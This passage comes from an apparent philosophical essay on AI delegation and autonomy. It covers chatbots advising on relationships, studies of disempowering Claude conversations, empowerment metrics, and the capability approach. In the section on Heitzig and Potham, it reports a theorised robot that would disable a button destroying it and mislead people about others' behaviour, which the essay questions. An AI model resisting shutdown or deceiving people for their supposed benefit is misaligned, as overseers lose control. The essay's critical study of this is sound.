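Buijsman and colleagues do not want to preserve every skill. A programmer may lose some of her ability to write code alone but produce better programs with AI, and they think this loss may not be worth worrying about. Giving up control over one's decisions and values is much more serious. This distinction suggests an answer to Levy's second question. It matters mainly that people themselves have the abilities they use to decide what they want and to judge whether their tools are helping them get it.

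An endoscopist who uses AI can keep these abilities fairly easily. The software points to a spot, and she looks at it and decides whether it is a polyp. Each suggestion serves an aim she already has. If her unassisted detection rate stays the same, the extra polyps she finds with AI are a clear gain in what she can do. If that rate falls, she may still find more with AI than she did without it, but she will be less able to notice what the software misses. Her patients will also be worse off whenever the software is unavailable, so her hospital would need other doctors or a backup system ready.

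Nadia has less skill to lose because she was never good at trading, so her improved prospect of retiring at sixty can be a real gain. But she needs to know enough about money to tell whether the agent is following her instructions, and she has to keep deciding for herself what the savings are for. If she loses that knowledge and stops making those decisions, she and the agent may earn more together every year while she becomes less able to tell whether the money is going where she wants.

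## Chatbots consulted on personal and moral questions

Nadia's agent works towards goals she has set. People also turn to AI when they don't know what their goals are. Suppose Hannah has lived with Tom for nine years and they have a six-year-old daughter. Tom is often contemptuous towards her, and she no longer knows whether she loves him. Over several evenings she describes all this to a chatbot and asks whether she should leave. It answers that Tom is emotionally abusive and that she deserves better. She moves out the following week.

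Nobody forced Hannah to ask the question or to follow the answer. If the chatbot reasons better about relationships than she does, the argument for delegation implies that she became more autonomous by doing what it recommended. Many people would find that hard to accept, though they would not object to her asking it how to divide a joint mortgage.

### Deferring about facts and about values

In philosophy, to defer is to accept something because someone else says it. *What's Wrong with Moral Deference?* compares deferring on factual questions, which we do all the time, with deferring on moral ones. It is sensible for a driver to believe her brakes are worn because a mechanic told her so, but someone who believes that eating meat is wrong only because a friend told her so seems to be missing something.

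One suggested explanation is that moral truths are open to everyone, so nobody needs an expert. The paper rejects this, because it is reasonable for most of us to defer to a mechanic simply because we have not learned about cars, whether or not we could have. Another explanation is that deferring on moral questions shows a lack of autonomy or authenticity. On this view, a person should understand the reasons for her moral beliefs, even though she need not know why her car's brakes have worn out.

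*Why Think for Yourself* quotes a more precise definition from the philosopher Sandy Goldberg, on which an autonomous thinker bases her judgments on reasons that she has, whose significance she appreciates, and which she could explain if asked. Hannah may fail this test, because if Tom asks why she is leaving, she might only be able to repeat what the chatbot told her. But the driver fails it too, so the definition can't by itself explain why deferring about values seems worse. A better explanation is that the driver already wants a safe car and uses the mechanic's knowledge to get one, whereas Hannah is letting the chatbot decide what she wants.

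Brown argues in *Deferring to Expertise whilst Maintaining Autonomy* that depending on experts, as patients depend on doctors, is not troubling in itself, but that doctors' expertise is likely to be deficient in several ways. If that is right, we should ask which parts of Hannah's question a chatbot has expertise in. It may know a good deal about custody law and the cost of renting a second flat, and she can check what it tells her. It knows much less about whether Tom will change, because it has heard only her side. It is also hard to say what would count as expertise on whether a settled home for her daughter matters more than her own happiness. If Raz is right that some options are incommensurable, there may be no answer for an expert to find until Hannah decides what she cares about most.

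So deferring about values is worse mainly where no expert exists or where the answer partly depends on the person asking. It isn't always wrong. If Tom had spent years persuading Hannah that every quarrel was her fault, she would have good reason to defer to an outsider's judgement rather than trust her own, and she would understand that reason.

Cosmos Institute's *Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude* sets out four arguments for deferring to AI much more widely, and rejects them all. The arguments are that people neglect distant and large-scale harms, that their moral intuitions evolved for life in small tribes, that they fail to coordinate, and that they are bad at satisfying their own preferences. The first three might show that Hannah ought to defer on some moral questions for the sake of the world, but not that she would be governing her own life by doing so. The fourth comes closer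 to showing this, but it assumes that she already has a settled preference about Tom, and she asked the chatbot because she doesn't.

### An advisor that applies the user's own principles

In 2018 Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an "artificial moral advisor". They started from Roderick Firth's ideal observer, an imaginary judge who knows all the facts and is impartial, dispassionate and consistent. Firth's observer would give everyone the same verdict, but their advisor would combine the user's own principles with the relevant facts and recommend what best fitted those principles. They argue that this would enhance people's moral autonomy, in keeping with Savulescu's earlier view that better reasoning generally makes people more autonomous.

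Hannah might tell the advisor that people should keep their promises, that children do best with both parents, and that nobody should have to live with contempt. It could then remind her of facts she had overlooked, or point out that she urged her sister to leave a man who behaved much as Tom does. This decision support would improve her reasoning if she followed it. But her principles conflict, and if she hasn't decided which matters most, an advisor that gives her a verdict must rank them for her.

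A single principle can support opposite recommendations. For an experiment on moral advice in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write replies to everyday dilemmas, arguing for each option from each of two competing values. One dilemma is whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work. An advisor that values caring for others can recommend the party because being there shows care. It can also recommend staying at home because people who overextend themselves can't sustain a friendship. The researchers kept only dilemmas for which readers could reliably identify both the recommendation and the value behind it. Likewise, an advisor could apply Hannah's concern for her daughter and tell her either to stay or to go.

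Whether such a tool supports her judgement or replaces it therefore depends on what it does when her principles don't settle the matter. It could show her both arguments and leave the choice to her. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, recommends something similar. He thinks the complexity of modern life may overwhelm people without AI, but that with it they may drift into "autocomplete for life". He proposes AI that, like Socrates, asks questions to help users inquire for themselves instead of framing choices to steer them. Such an AI might ask Hannah what would have to change for her to want to stay.

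Questions can steer people too. A chatbot that asks Hannah "Why do you put up with him?" is more or less telling her to leave. And if Tom were violent, she would need the phone number of a refuge more than questions to help her reflect.

### The practical wisdom objection

Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman worry about AI even when its decisions are fairer than people's. Yang (2026) traces their objection to Aristotle in *Against Moral Deference*. Practical wisdom, or *phronesis*, is the ability to judge what matters in a particular situation and what to do about it. People develop it by using it, and for Aristotle, using it is both part of living well and a means to other good things. Eisikovits and Feldman worry that if machines gradually take over decisions about matters such as hiring and lending, people will lose an activity through which they become and remain good.

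The objection applies at least as well to Hannah's question. By thinking it through, she might learn how much unkindness she is prepared to accept and what she owes to someone she once loved. She will need to know both in her next relationship. Losing practical wisdom would be more serious than losing a technical skill. However, one conversation with a chatbot, like one with a wise aunt, is unlikely to damage her practical wisdom. The objection is strongest when people ask chatbots about everything.

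Yang replies by considering artificial moral agents. Unlike Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor, these imagined machines would choose their own ethical standards. On Aristotle's account, people are responsible for an action only if they control it and know what they are doing. Yang thinks the machines could control their actions but could not know what they were doing, because recognising what matters morally takes a capacity for feelings such as fear, pity and shame. They could not bear responsibility, so people could not offload moral judgement onto them. People would have to stay involved in the deliberation, which could strengthen their practical wisdom.

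This reply is too optimistic. Hannah can't transfer responsibility to the chatbot, but she can still let its answer replace her own judgement. She has followed it although Tom will blame her and not the software. Responsibility can even make people defer more, as with the doctors who follow software's advice on opioids because they fear for their licences. A more promising reply is that a chatbot can give people material for exercising practical wisdom. If Hannah asked it for the best case for staying and then argued with it, she would be exercising her judgement.

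### What Hannah owes to Tom

Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that it would be wrong to hand our gravest decisions about other people to AI, even if it always reached the same conclusions as human experts. Her main examples are the decisions that judges make about defendants, doctors make about patients, and citizens make for a shared society. A defendant facing life in prison is entitled to what Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, which we owe to people simply because they are moral agents. To show it, someone has to "bear the moral weight" of the sentence, which means endorsing it for this particular person and understanding what it will do to their life.

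Susienka holds that an AI system can't do this, because it lacks self-consciousness and doesn't share human vulnerability. She also doesn't think it is enough for a person to approve the system's output, since people under pressure to be efficient will rarely override it. She concludes that people should have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases.

Susienka's supporting argument against statistical predictions is weaker. She says that they treat people as members of a kind, and that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability. But good doctors also rely on statistics about similar patients, and we don't think they disrespect their patients by doing so. Her main argument doesn't need this claim, because even a judgement based entirely on one person's circumstances would lack recognition if nobody took responsibility for it.

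Unlike anyone in Susienka's examples, Hannah is making a decision about her own life, but she also has obligations to Tom and their daughter. If Tom discovered that she had ended their nine-year relationship on a chatbot's verdict, he could reasonably complain that she had never really considered him. He would have no such complaint if she had thought about the verdict and adopted it as her own judgment, or if she had only used the chatbot to find a solicitor.

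This objection mostly concerns how Hannah treats other people, and a person can treat others badly while being fully autonomous. But Susienka also argues that outsourcing harms the people who do it. Drawing on John Dewey, she says that people who let machines act for them may stop seeing themselves as responsible for their societies. Similarly, if Hannah came to think that questions about her relationships were not hers to answer, she would lose the sense of authority that Mackenzie calls self-authorisation.

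### Danaher's defence of AI assistants

Danaher argued in *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants* (2018) that AI assistants need not undermine autonomy. He was responding to critics such as David Krakauer, who compares recommendation software to the lotus in the *Odyssey*, which made sailors forget that they wanted to go home. Danaher tests such worries against Raz's three conditions for autonomy.

Danaher takes the condition about mental abilities to require that a person choose for reasons she can understand. An assistant's workings may be opaque to its user, but she can still understand why she relies on it. He sees a serious problem only if she comes to defer to it automatically. He thinks assistants can help with options, because people often face far more films, books and products than they can compare.

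Independence is harder to secure. The companies that make assistants want to profit from them, and an assistant can keep adjusting what it shows a user as it learns about her, which Karen Yeung calls "hypernudging". Danaher accepts that this may call for regulation but thinks critics exaggerate the danger. Nobody's preferences are entirely of her own making, and for centuries the Church had enormous influence over what ordinary Europeans could choose. People can also reject an assistant's suggestions or stop using it. He advises against using one when there are few options to sort through and the user finds the company's motives abhorrent.

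This defence works well for choosing a restaurant but less well for Hannah, who has two main options and doesn't need software to narrow them down. She can explain why she trusted the chatbot, perhaps because it seemed to understand her, but that is a poor reason if it would have seemed equally understanding to Tom. Danaher's confidence in the user's veto rests partly on the claim that nobody can judge better than the user whether a choice has made her happy. Hannah can make that judgement only after she has left, and it wouldn't show whether the choice was her own.

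Danaher takes Evan Selinger's objection about personal relationships more seriously, calling it formidable. Selinger argues that an affectionate message is valuable partly because the sender is thinking of you as she writes it, so automating the message destroys some of its value. Danaher limits the objection to acts that we value for the conscious attention behind them. Since then, chatbots have become able to write such messages at any length, and some people use them to conduct much of a romance.

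### Evidence from 1.5 million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of this and other kinds of dependence in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Some of the researchers work for Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, the team had language models classify the conversations and summarise the patterns. In a validation test, more than 95% of the model's ratings came within one level of a human's, a fairly generous standard on a four-level scale.

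They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentic to her values, or her actions don't fit her values. For example, she might be deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, pressure her into ranking economic needs above nature, or draft a public comment that misstates her position. The first is a failure of understanding, which falls under the competence condition, and the other two concern authenticity.

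A transcript rarely shows what a person truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for each kind of distortion. They also looked for signs that distortion had happened, such as expressions of regret.

| What the chatbot might distort | What counted as potential for distortion | Conversations with signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The chatbot confirms false beliefs or invents information | 0.048% |
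| Value judgements | The user leaves moral judgements to the chatbot | None found |
| Actions | The user leaves value-laden decisions or actions to the chatbot | 0.018% |

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Severe potential of the other two kinds was rarer, but each kind appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

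Some of the patterns closely resemble Hannah's case. Claude called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them, without helping them work out what they valued in a relationship. Other users asked for word-for-word messages to send to people they were dating, and for when to send them. The researchers' summaries paraphrase users' regrets, such as "it wasn't me". Most users in these conversations had asked for verdicts or scripts, and few objected to what they got. This is further evidence against Yang's reply, because these people handed over moral thinking to a system that could not take responsibility for it.

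The 8% figure for people who talk to Claude about their relationships includes anyone who asks for a moral verdict and gets the one she would have reached herself, so it doesn't show that 8% lose some of their authenticity. Sharma and colleagues say that deference is a problem only if it leads to false beliefs, inauthentic judgements or actions that don't fit a person's values. The figures for actual distortion are probably too low, since they include only people who revealed it in the same conversation. The researchers found no actual distortion of values, but this isn't reassuring, because if a chatbot had changed what Hannah valued, she might judge the change by her new values and see nothing to regret.

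### What people say they would delegate

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults who had used AI how much of various tasks they would want it to do, from 0 for none to 4 for all. Travel scored highest, averaging 2.40, closely followed by communication at 2.37. Mental health and emotional support scored lowest at 1.51, and in 32% of cases respondents wanted AI to do none of the task. Respondents also wanted to delegate less when they worried that automation would make their lives less fulfilling.

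Many respondents described having AI do much of the work while they approved the important decisions. But of the written answers the researchers could classify, only about 9% explicitly asked to keep approval, choice or a power to override. The high score for communication is hard to interpret, because an average doesn't distinguish a message to a landlord from a message to a husband. In the Claude conversations, the messages people regretted were those to partners and family.

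Park and colleagues asked what people look for in an advisor. Their 121 participants, from the United States and Britain, completed a questionnaire about their values. They then read eight dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisors, and chose which advisor they would want to ask about a similar decision. One advisor recommended the option that the participant's values favoured and used those values to argue for it. Another recommended the same option for reasons that the participant cared about less. The third used the participant's values to argue for the opposite option.

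Participants chose the third advisor 40% of the time, the first 31% and the second 29%. When two advisors recommended the same option, sharing the participant's reasons made no detectable difference, so the results don't clearly show that people care more about shared reasons than shared conclusions. People may like to hear a case against their first inclination if it appeals to something they care about. The third advisor may also have sometimes recommended what participants would really have done, because the researchers inferred the favoured option from the questionnaire instead of asking.

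The preference disappeared when participants considered using the same advisors for new tasks. They refused all three advisors 12% of the time when they would only consult one, 27% when it would draft a message and 38% when it would act for them. People with stronger values were more likely to refuse advice and drafts. So sharing someone's values isn't enough to get an advisor her permission to act, which counts against treating Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor as a step towards delegation.

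### Authenticity, satisfaction and the feeling of control

Hannah might say that she is happy with the chatbot's advice and that the decision felt like hers, but neither is good evidence that it was. Sharma and colleagues also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share of positive ratings was higher than average in conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, and in those where users had apparently adopted false beliefs. It was well below average where there were signs that users' value judgements or actions had actually been distorted, but those signs often included regret, so low ratings were to be expected. Users' approval seems to depend on whether they have noticed a problem, and people who have been misled usually don't notice.

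The feeling of control is unreliable for a different reason, since it can weaken even as decisions improve. In *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone. Whenever the drone got into difficulty, the screen showed six possible actions, and a simulated AI let participants select one, two, four or all six, depending on their group. The correct action was always available in the rounds used to measure accuracy, so people with only one option made better decisions. But they felt less autonomous and found the work less meaningful than people with two options or six, and the gap in felt autonomy grew as the experiment went on.

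This is a reason to give people real choices at work, even when software can identify the right answer. But the study found no comparable gap between people who chose from six options and people who chose from two after the AI had removed the other four. A chatbot could have a similar effect on Hannah by asking whether she wanted to leave now or after Christmas. She might feel she was deciding for herself and not notice that the chatbot had left out the option of staying.

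To learn whether her decision was authentic, researchers would need to know what she valued beforehand, how the conversation changed it, and whether she still endorsed the decision months later, knowing how the chatbot had influenced her. None of these four studies did this. The Claude conversations show that some people disown what they did on a chatbot's advice, but we don't know how many others acted against their values without realising it.

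Hannah can do part of the test herself. She could start a new conversation, describe the relationship as Tom would, and ask whether he should leave her. If the chatbot took his side, she would know that its first answer depended heavily on how she had told the story. She would still have to decide whether her version was fair and what she wanted to do about the relationship.

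## An AI whose objective is to increase human power

Hannah didn't know what she wanted, so an AI built to give people what they want would have had to guess. Some researchers propose that an AI could help people without guessing by increasing what they are able to do, whatever their goals turn out to be. To build such a system, they have to define ability precisely enough for software to calculate it, and their definitions lead to different conclusions about delegation.

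### Empowerment in bits

In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure called empowerment, which is how much a person's actions can determine what happens later. Formally, it is the largest amount of information that her actions can carry about future states of the world. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) explains that when nothing is random, a person whose choices can lead to *n* distinguishable courses of events has log₂ *n* bits of empowerment, where one bit corresponds to a single yes-or-no choice.

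Suppose that Nadia can put her savings into any of four funds, each with a different outcome.

| Arrangement | Outcomes her choices can produce | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| She invests alone | 4 | log₂ 4 = 2 bits |
| An agent obeys her and gives her access to four more funds | 8 | log₂ 8 = 3 bits |
| An agent always buys the best fund | 1 | log₂ 1 = 0 bits |

The agent that always buys the best fund may earn her the most money, but nothing she does affects the result. Empowerment, like effective power, depends on what would have happened if she had chosen differently. So an AI that maximised her empowerment would obey her and not take over, even if it knew which fund was best.

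*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies a version of this idea to language models. Under certain assumptions, its method trains an assistant to write the text that a person would gain little empowerment from writing herself. The method estimates that empowerment from how predictable the text is. If Nadia were writing to her brother about money, such an assistant might supply the standard phrases and let her decide how much to offer.

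### Influence over the wrong things

Empowerment takes no account of what a person wants to achieve. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues illustrate this with someone who has four possible goals and three moves. An assistant can arrange her surroundings in one of two ways:

- She gets a board of seven switches. On each move she can flip one switch or do nothing, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible sequences, or 9 bits. None of her goals can be reached.
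- The switches are frozen, but she can reach any one of her goals on any of the three moves, or none at all. That makes 13 possible sequences, or about 3.7 bits.

An assistant that maximised empowerment would give her the switches. Similarly, a bank could let Nadia arrange its app in 512 ways but offer her only one fund.

Empowerment also doesn't measure whether people get what they ask for. If an agent bought bonds whenever Nadia asked for shares, and shares whenever she asked for bonds, her instructions would still determine the result, so she would keep her 1 bit of empowerment. But as long as she asked for what she wanted, she would never get it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a similar result for a related measure, how much an observer could learn about a person's goal from what happens. In their example, a working interface and a swapped one both score 0.9 bits, although people reach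 their goals 90% of the time with the working interface and never with the swapped one. They conclude that any guarantee about people's power must come from measuring whether people can attain their goals, but they do not claim that even this would be a safe objective by itself.

### Counting attainable goals

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed a measure of this kind. They derived a revised version from axioms in a second paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). The AI, which they call a robot, does not try to find out which goal a person has. It considers every goal she might have and estimates how well she would do if she pursued it. Her power is then

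*I* = log₂ Σ *C*(*g*)^ζ

where

- *g* is a possible goal, meaning any set of states of the world that she might want to bring about;
- *C*(*g*) is her ability to attain that goal, from 0 if she cannot reach it to 1 if she already has. In between, it is her probability of reaching the goal, reduced by a discount factor γₕ for each step it takes;
- ζ (zeta) is a number above 1 that gives extra weight to goals she can attain reliably, and Heitzig and Potham suggest setting it to 2;
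- Σ adds the results for all her possible goals, and log₂ converts the total into bits.

If each fund's outcome is one of Nadia's possible goals, and she can attain it at once and for certain, the three arrangements again score 2, 3 and 0 bits. But the agent that swaps shares and bonds no longer scores well, because *C* is 0 for both. Coin tosses illustrate the effect of ζ. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power. If she can only choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in all, she can attain each outcome with a probability of one half. The sum is 4 × (½)² = 1, so she has 0 bits.

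This measure also allows for human error. People make more mistakes when they have more options, so the robot would limit how many it offers. In a simple model, the best number of options is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably the person picks what she wants. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, this gives 19 options, but she would pick the one she wanted only 53% of the time, compared with 83% if she had five. For a decision about a pension, most people would surely prefer the shorter menu. Raising ζ to 5 would reduce the number of options to about five, so choosing this seemingly technical setting involves a judgement about how much reliability to give up for a wider range of options.

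### Sharing power among people

An assistant that increases one person's power can reduce someone else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant in 400 small grids, where the assistant could move boxes that blocked people's way. It compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random.

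Assistants trained to maximise the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's in 27% to 56% of grids, depending on what the assistant could do. Assistants trained to infer the user's goal and help with it reduced the bystander's empowerment in 49% to 96%. The 96% came from a version in which the assistant could freeze the bystander. In another version, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them pushed them towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal. These assistants had no reason to harm the bystander, but their objectives didn't include the bystander's interests.

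Yang and colleagues added the bystander's empowerment to the assistant's objective. The bystander then gained in 52% of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had done harm, and the rest showed no significant effect, but the user reached fewer goals.

Heitzig and Potham build a concern for other people into their objective from the start. They combine everyone's individual power as

*P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ*I*)

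Here Σ adds over all the people affected, and ξ (xi) is a positive number that sets how strongly the robot avoids inequality. With ξ = 1, the formula gives these results for Nadia and her brother:

| Nadia's power | Her brother's power | Combined power *P* |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 2 bits | 1 |
| 1 bit | 3 bits | 0.68 |
| 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 0 bits | 10 bits | −0.001 |

The robot would leave each of them with one yes-or-no choice rather than take away Nadia's to give her brother a choice among 1,024 outcomes. No increase in his power could make up for the loss of her last choice. Heitzig and Potham admit that this may seem extreme but defend it on the grounds that everyone has some minimal rights.

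To take account of the future, they calculate long-term power as

*L* = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵣ^*u* · 2^(−η*P*ᵤ))^ρ]

In this formula, *P*ᵤ is the combined power *u* steps from now, and Σ adds over the present and all later steps. The robot's discount factor γᵣ, between 0 and 1, gives less weight to distant steps. A larger η (eta) makes the robot prefer power that stays steady over time. E averages over the possible futures, and a larger ρ (rho) makes the robot more averse to uncertainty. The robot favours actions that lead to a higher *L* but does not always take the one with the highest *L*, in case the formula leaves out something important about power.

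### What such a robot would do

In 2025, Heitzig and Potham tested their earlier version in a small grid where a locked door separated a person from her goal. The robot did not know the goal and treated every open square as a possible one. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that a robot can learn to help without guessing someone's goal. But the grid contained only one person and one door, so people's interests could not conflict and there was little doubt about what would help.

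The 2026 paper uses simple models to work out what the robot would do, and reports no experiments. If a person gave the wrong order 10% of the time, the robot would ask her to confirm each order once before acting. With a discount factor of 0.99, this confirmation raises her ability to get what she wants from 0.89 to 0.96, and a second one would not improve it. Like the three-day delay on Nadia's large orders, the rule applies regardless of what the person has ordered. The robot would also commit in advance to responding to commands in particular ways, because people can plan better when they know how it will react.

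Other predictions are more worrying. The robot would usually let people pause it, but it would disable a button that destroyed it, because destroying it would permanently deprive people of its help. It might also mislead people about how others will behave, if accurate beliefs would lead them to coordinate badly. Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether such behaviour is undesirable, since the robot would do these things only when they increase people's combined power. But this reasoning assumes that the formula captures everything that matters about power. If Nadia's agent refused to be dismissed because she could achieve more with it, its calculation might be correct, but she would still have lost control over whether to use it.

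As remedies, they suggest that designers could penalise the robot when people's beliefs about one another were false. Designers could also make the robot assume that it might at some point start acting at random, or even reducing people's power. It would then have a reason to make sure that people could manage without it.

### A model of assistance

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, use mathematics for a different purpose. They want to describe when an AI system really helps someone, and they do not intend software to apply their criteria automatically. Their model builds on Sen and Nussbaum. What a person can do and be depends on her resources, her own characteristics, the society she lives in, and how she uses what she has. They represent her options with three sets:

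- *Q* contains every combination of functionings she could achieve.
- *Q\** contains the combinations in *Q* that keep her at or above a minimum level of each basic capability.
- *M* contains the best lives available to her by her own considered values. A life belongs in *M* if no other available life is better by one of her values and at least as good by all the others.

An interaction with an AI system is morally permissible only if it meets two conditions. It must leave the person at least one way of living above all the minimums, so that *Q\** is not empty. It must also leave her with an option that is at least as good, by her values, as each life in *M*.

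London and Heidari also distinguish weak benefits from meaningful ones. A voice-controlled speaker gives most people only a weak benefit, because playing music without picking up a phone doesn't advance their plans. A benefit is meaningful if it improves a person's access to basic capabilities or to the best lives open to her. Nadia's savings agent benefits her meaningfully, since it makes retirement at sixty possible and she can still trade for herself if she wants to.

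The model distinguishes considered values from passing preferences, such as Nadia's wish to sell in a panic. An AI that maximised empowerment would treat selling as just another outcome she should be able to reach.

### Paternalism, coercion and domination

London and Heidari use this distinction to explain when paternalism is justified. In their example, a man deep in conversation boards the wrong train, and his friend pulls him off. The friend is justified if four things are true: she knows what he would choose if he were well informed, he is unaware of some relevant fact, she has no chance to tell him, and her action is proportionate. They think such cases are rare. An agent that blocked Nadia's order to sell would usually fail the test, because it could explain the fall in prices to her first. The case is different if Nadia set up the block herself, like someone who installs software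 to stop herself sending messages when drunk.

The model describes several other ways in which one party can go wrong in influencing another:

| Relation | What the other party does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unjustified paternalism | Restricts her options for her own good without meeting the four conditions | The agent refuses to sell after she has thought it over |
| Coercion | Uses force, or threatens to make her worse off, without any right to do so | The bank threatens to lock her account unless she shares private messages |
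| Deception | Distorts or withholds information to change her choice | The agent hides cheaper funds |
| Exploitation | Steers her towards what profits someone else, regardless of her values | The agent buys whatever pays the bank most |
| Domination | Has enough power to make her choose what it wants, whatever she values | The bank can use any of these methods to direct her savings |

London and Heidari treat domination as the general category because in each case the person ends up acting on someone else's goals. On their account, these interactions are wrong largely because they leave the person with worse lives to choose from.

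However, their two conditions compare her options immediately before and after an interaction, so they do not rule out favour-dependence, in which a company has power over her that it has not used. The definition of domination in the table handles this case better because it concerns what the company could make her do.

### Which abilities are worth having

Heitzig and Potham count every possible goal equally. Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, give an example that challenges this approach. Becoming able to work as a hitman adds to what a person can do but does not help her flourish. They therefore assess AI tools by their effects on Nussbaum's ten central capabilities: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; relations with other species; play; and control over one's environment. They consider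 a tool ethically questionable if it harms any of these.

Ratti and Graves also examine conversion factors, the personal, social and environmental conditions that let someone make use of a resource. A bicycle expands people's capabilities in the Netherlands, where there are cycle paths, but not in a desert. Similarly, a savings agent is little use to someone whose bank will not connect to it. They think checking these conditions makes their approach practical for auditing medical AI, because an auditor can ask whether a tool's promised benefit will reach patients.

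A list of capabilities can show losses that a single score would miss. Nadia's agent increases her control over her material environment, but it could weaken her practical reason if she stopped thinking about what the money was for. In London and Heidari's model, each capability has its own minimum threshold, so greater wealth cannot make up for too little practical reason. But Ratti and Graves concede that it is unclear where Nussbaum's thresholds lie.

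Heitzig and Potham avoid lists because they are hard to compile and an AI would need a deep understanding of what each item means. A list would also give whoever wrote it a good deal of influence over what everyone's AI helped with. Heitzig and Potham suggest instead weighting each goal by how likely the person is to have it, which would make contract killing and boards full of useless switches count for less. But the AI would then have to estimate what people want, which the original proposal was meant to avoid. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also point out that a robot can raise its score by influencing which goals count, so any choice of goals creates a way to cheat.

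### Unused power and borrowed values

Another objection is that these measures do not depend on whether people use their power. If Nadia's agent would obey any of a thousand commands but she never gave one, she would score as highly as someone who directed a similar agent every day. A defender can reply that an AI should give people opportunities and leave them free not to take them, as Sen and Nussbaum want governments to do. This is a good reason not to make Nadia give orders, but a high score does not show that she is governing her life.

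Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a statistic that comes closer to measuring the power people actually exercise. It compares how often people achieve the goal they are pursuing with how often they would do so by chance. Researchers could calculate it from a system's usage records if they knew what each person was trying to do. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend it only for monitoring, because a system rewarded for a high figure would learn to distort it.

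The measures also do not capture whether a person's values are her own. If an advertiser persuaded Nadia to want tobacco shares, she would still be able to buy the same funds, so her power would not change. Heitzig and Potham's AI counts the goals Nadia lacks as much as those she has, so it gains nothing directly by making her easier to please. This removes one motive for the AI to manipulate her, but it does not protect her from manipulation by others. London and Heidari's model could count the change as a departure from her considered values, but it treats those values as fixed, so it offers no basis for criticising an influence that changed them too.

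### Markets with AI delegates

Economists have usually left such questions aside by taking people's preferences as given. The first welfare theorem states that, under certain conditions, a competitive market reaches an outcome where nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. These conditions include a market for everything that matters to people and no side effects that prices leave out. Perrier (2026) argues in *Post-AGI Economies* that the theorem also assumes that the person who chooses is the one whose welfare counts, and that her preferences do not depend on what others do to her. Both assumptions become doubtful when AI systems buy things for people and influence what they want.

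Perrier therefore makes a person's welfare depend on her rights over her own choices and on the institutions that protect them, as well as on the goods she has. Satisfying a preference that someone else induced does not count as equivalent to satisfying one she formed herself. The theorem still holds in this setting if contracts, prices or rules deal with all the effects of AI on people's autonomy. Perrier describes three ways this can fail:

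- An AI delegate pursues an imperfect estimate of what its user wants.
- A company changes its customers' beliefs or preferences without paying for the effect.
- AI-generated evidence makes fraudulent goods indistinguishable from genuine ones, so both sell at the same price.

Perrier proves that, under suitable conditions, a user who relies on an imperfect delegate loses at most twice the largest gap between the delegate's valuation of an option and her own. If Nadia's agent never misjudged a fund's value to her by more than 5 points, the fund it chose would be worth at most 10 points less to her than the best one she could afford.

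Perrier accepts the objection that these are ordinary market failures, but expects AI to make them much more common. Another objection is that economists could treat autonomy as one more thing people want. Perrier replies that people also need autonomy to form preferences, so it can't be just one preference among others.

The theorem does not show how to meet its conditions, and some of them, such as preventing uncompensated manipulation, are as hard as the problem itself. But the argument undermines a common way of judging whether delegation works, which is to infer what people want from what they buy, as economists often do. If thousands of savers used agents with the same mistaken estimate, sales of a fund could rise even though few of those savers would have chosen it.

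## Delegation that cannot be taken back

A saver whose agent misjudges what she wants can dismiss the agent if she has kept the power to do so. Two old cases concern people who give that power up. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax and orders them to tie him to the mast, and to tie him tighter if he begs to be released. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill considers a man who sells himself into slavery. Both men use their freedom to restrict it, but Ulysses seems to be in command of himself, while Mill's man seems to have thrown his freedom away.

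### Mill's argument and Feinberg's reply

Mill normally opposes interfering with people's choices about their own lives, partly because a voluntary choice is evidence that the person finds what he chooses desirable, or at least bearable. But a man who contracts to become a slave makes one free choice and gives up all later ones, so his staying is not evidence that slavery suits him. Mill concludes that the law should not enforce such a contract, because the principle of freedom cannot require that someone be "free not to be free".

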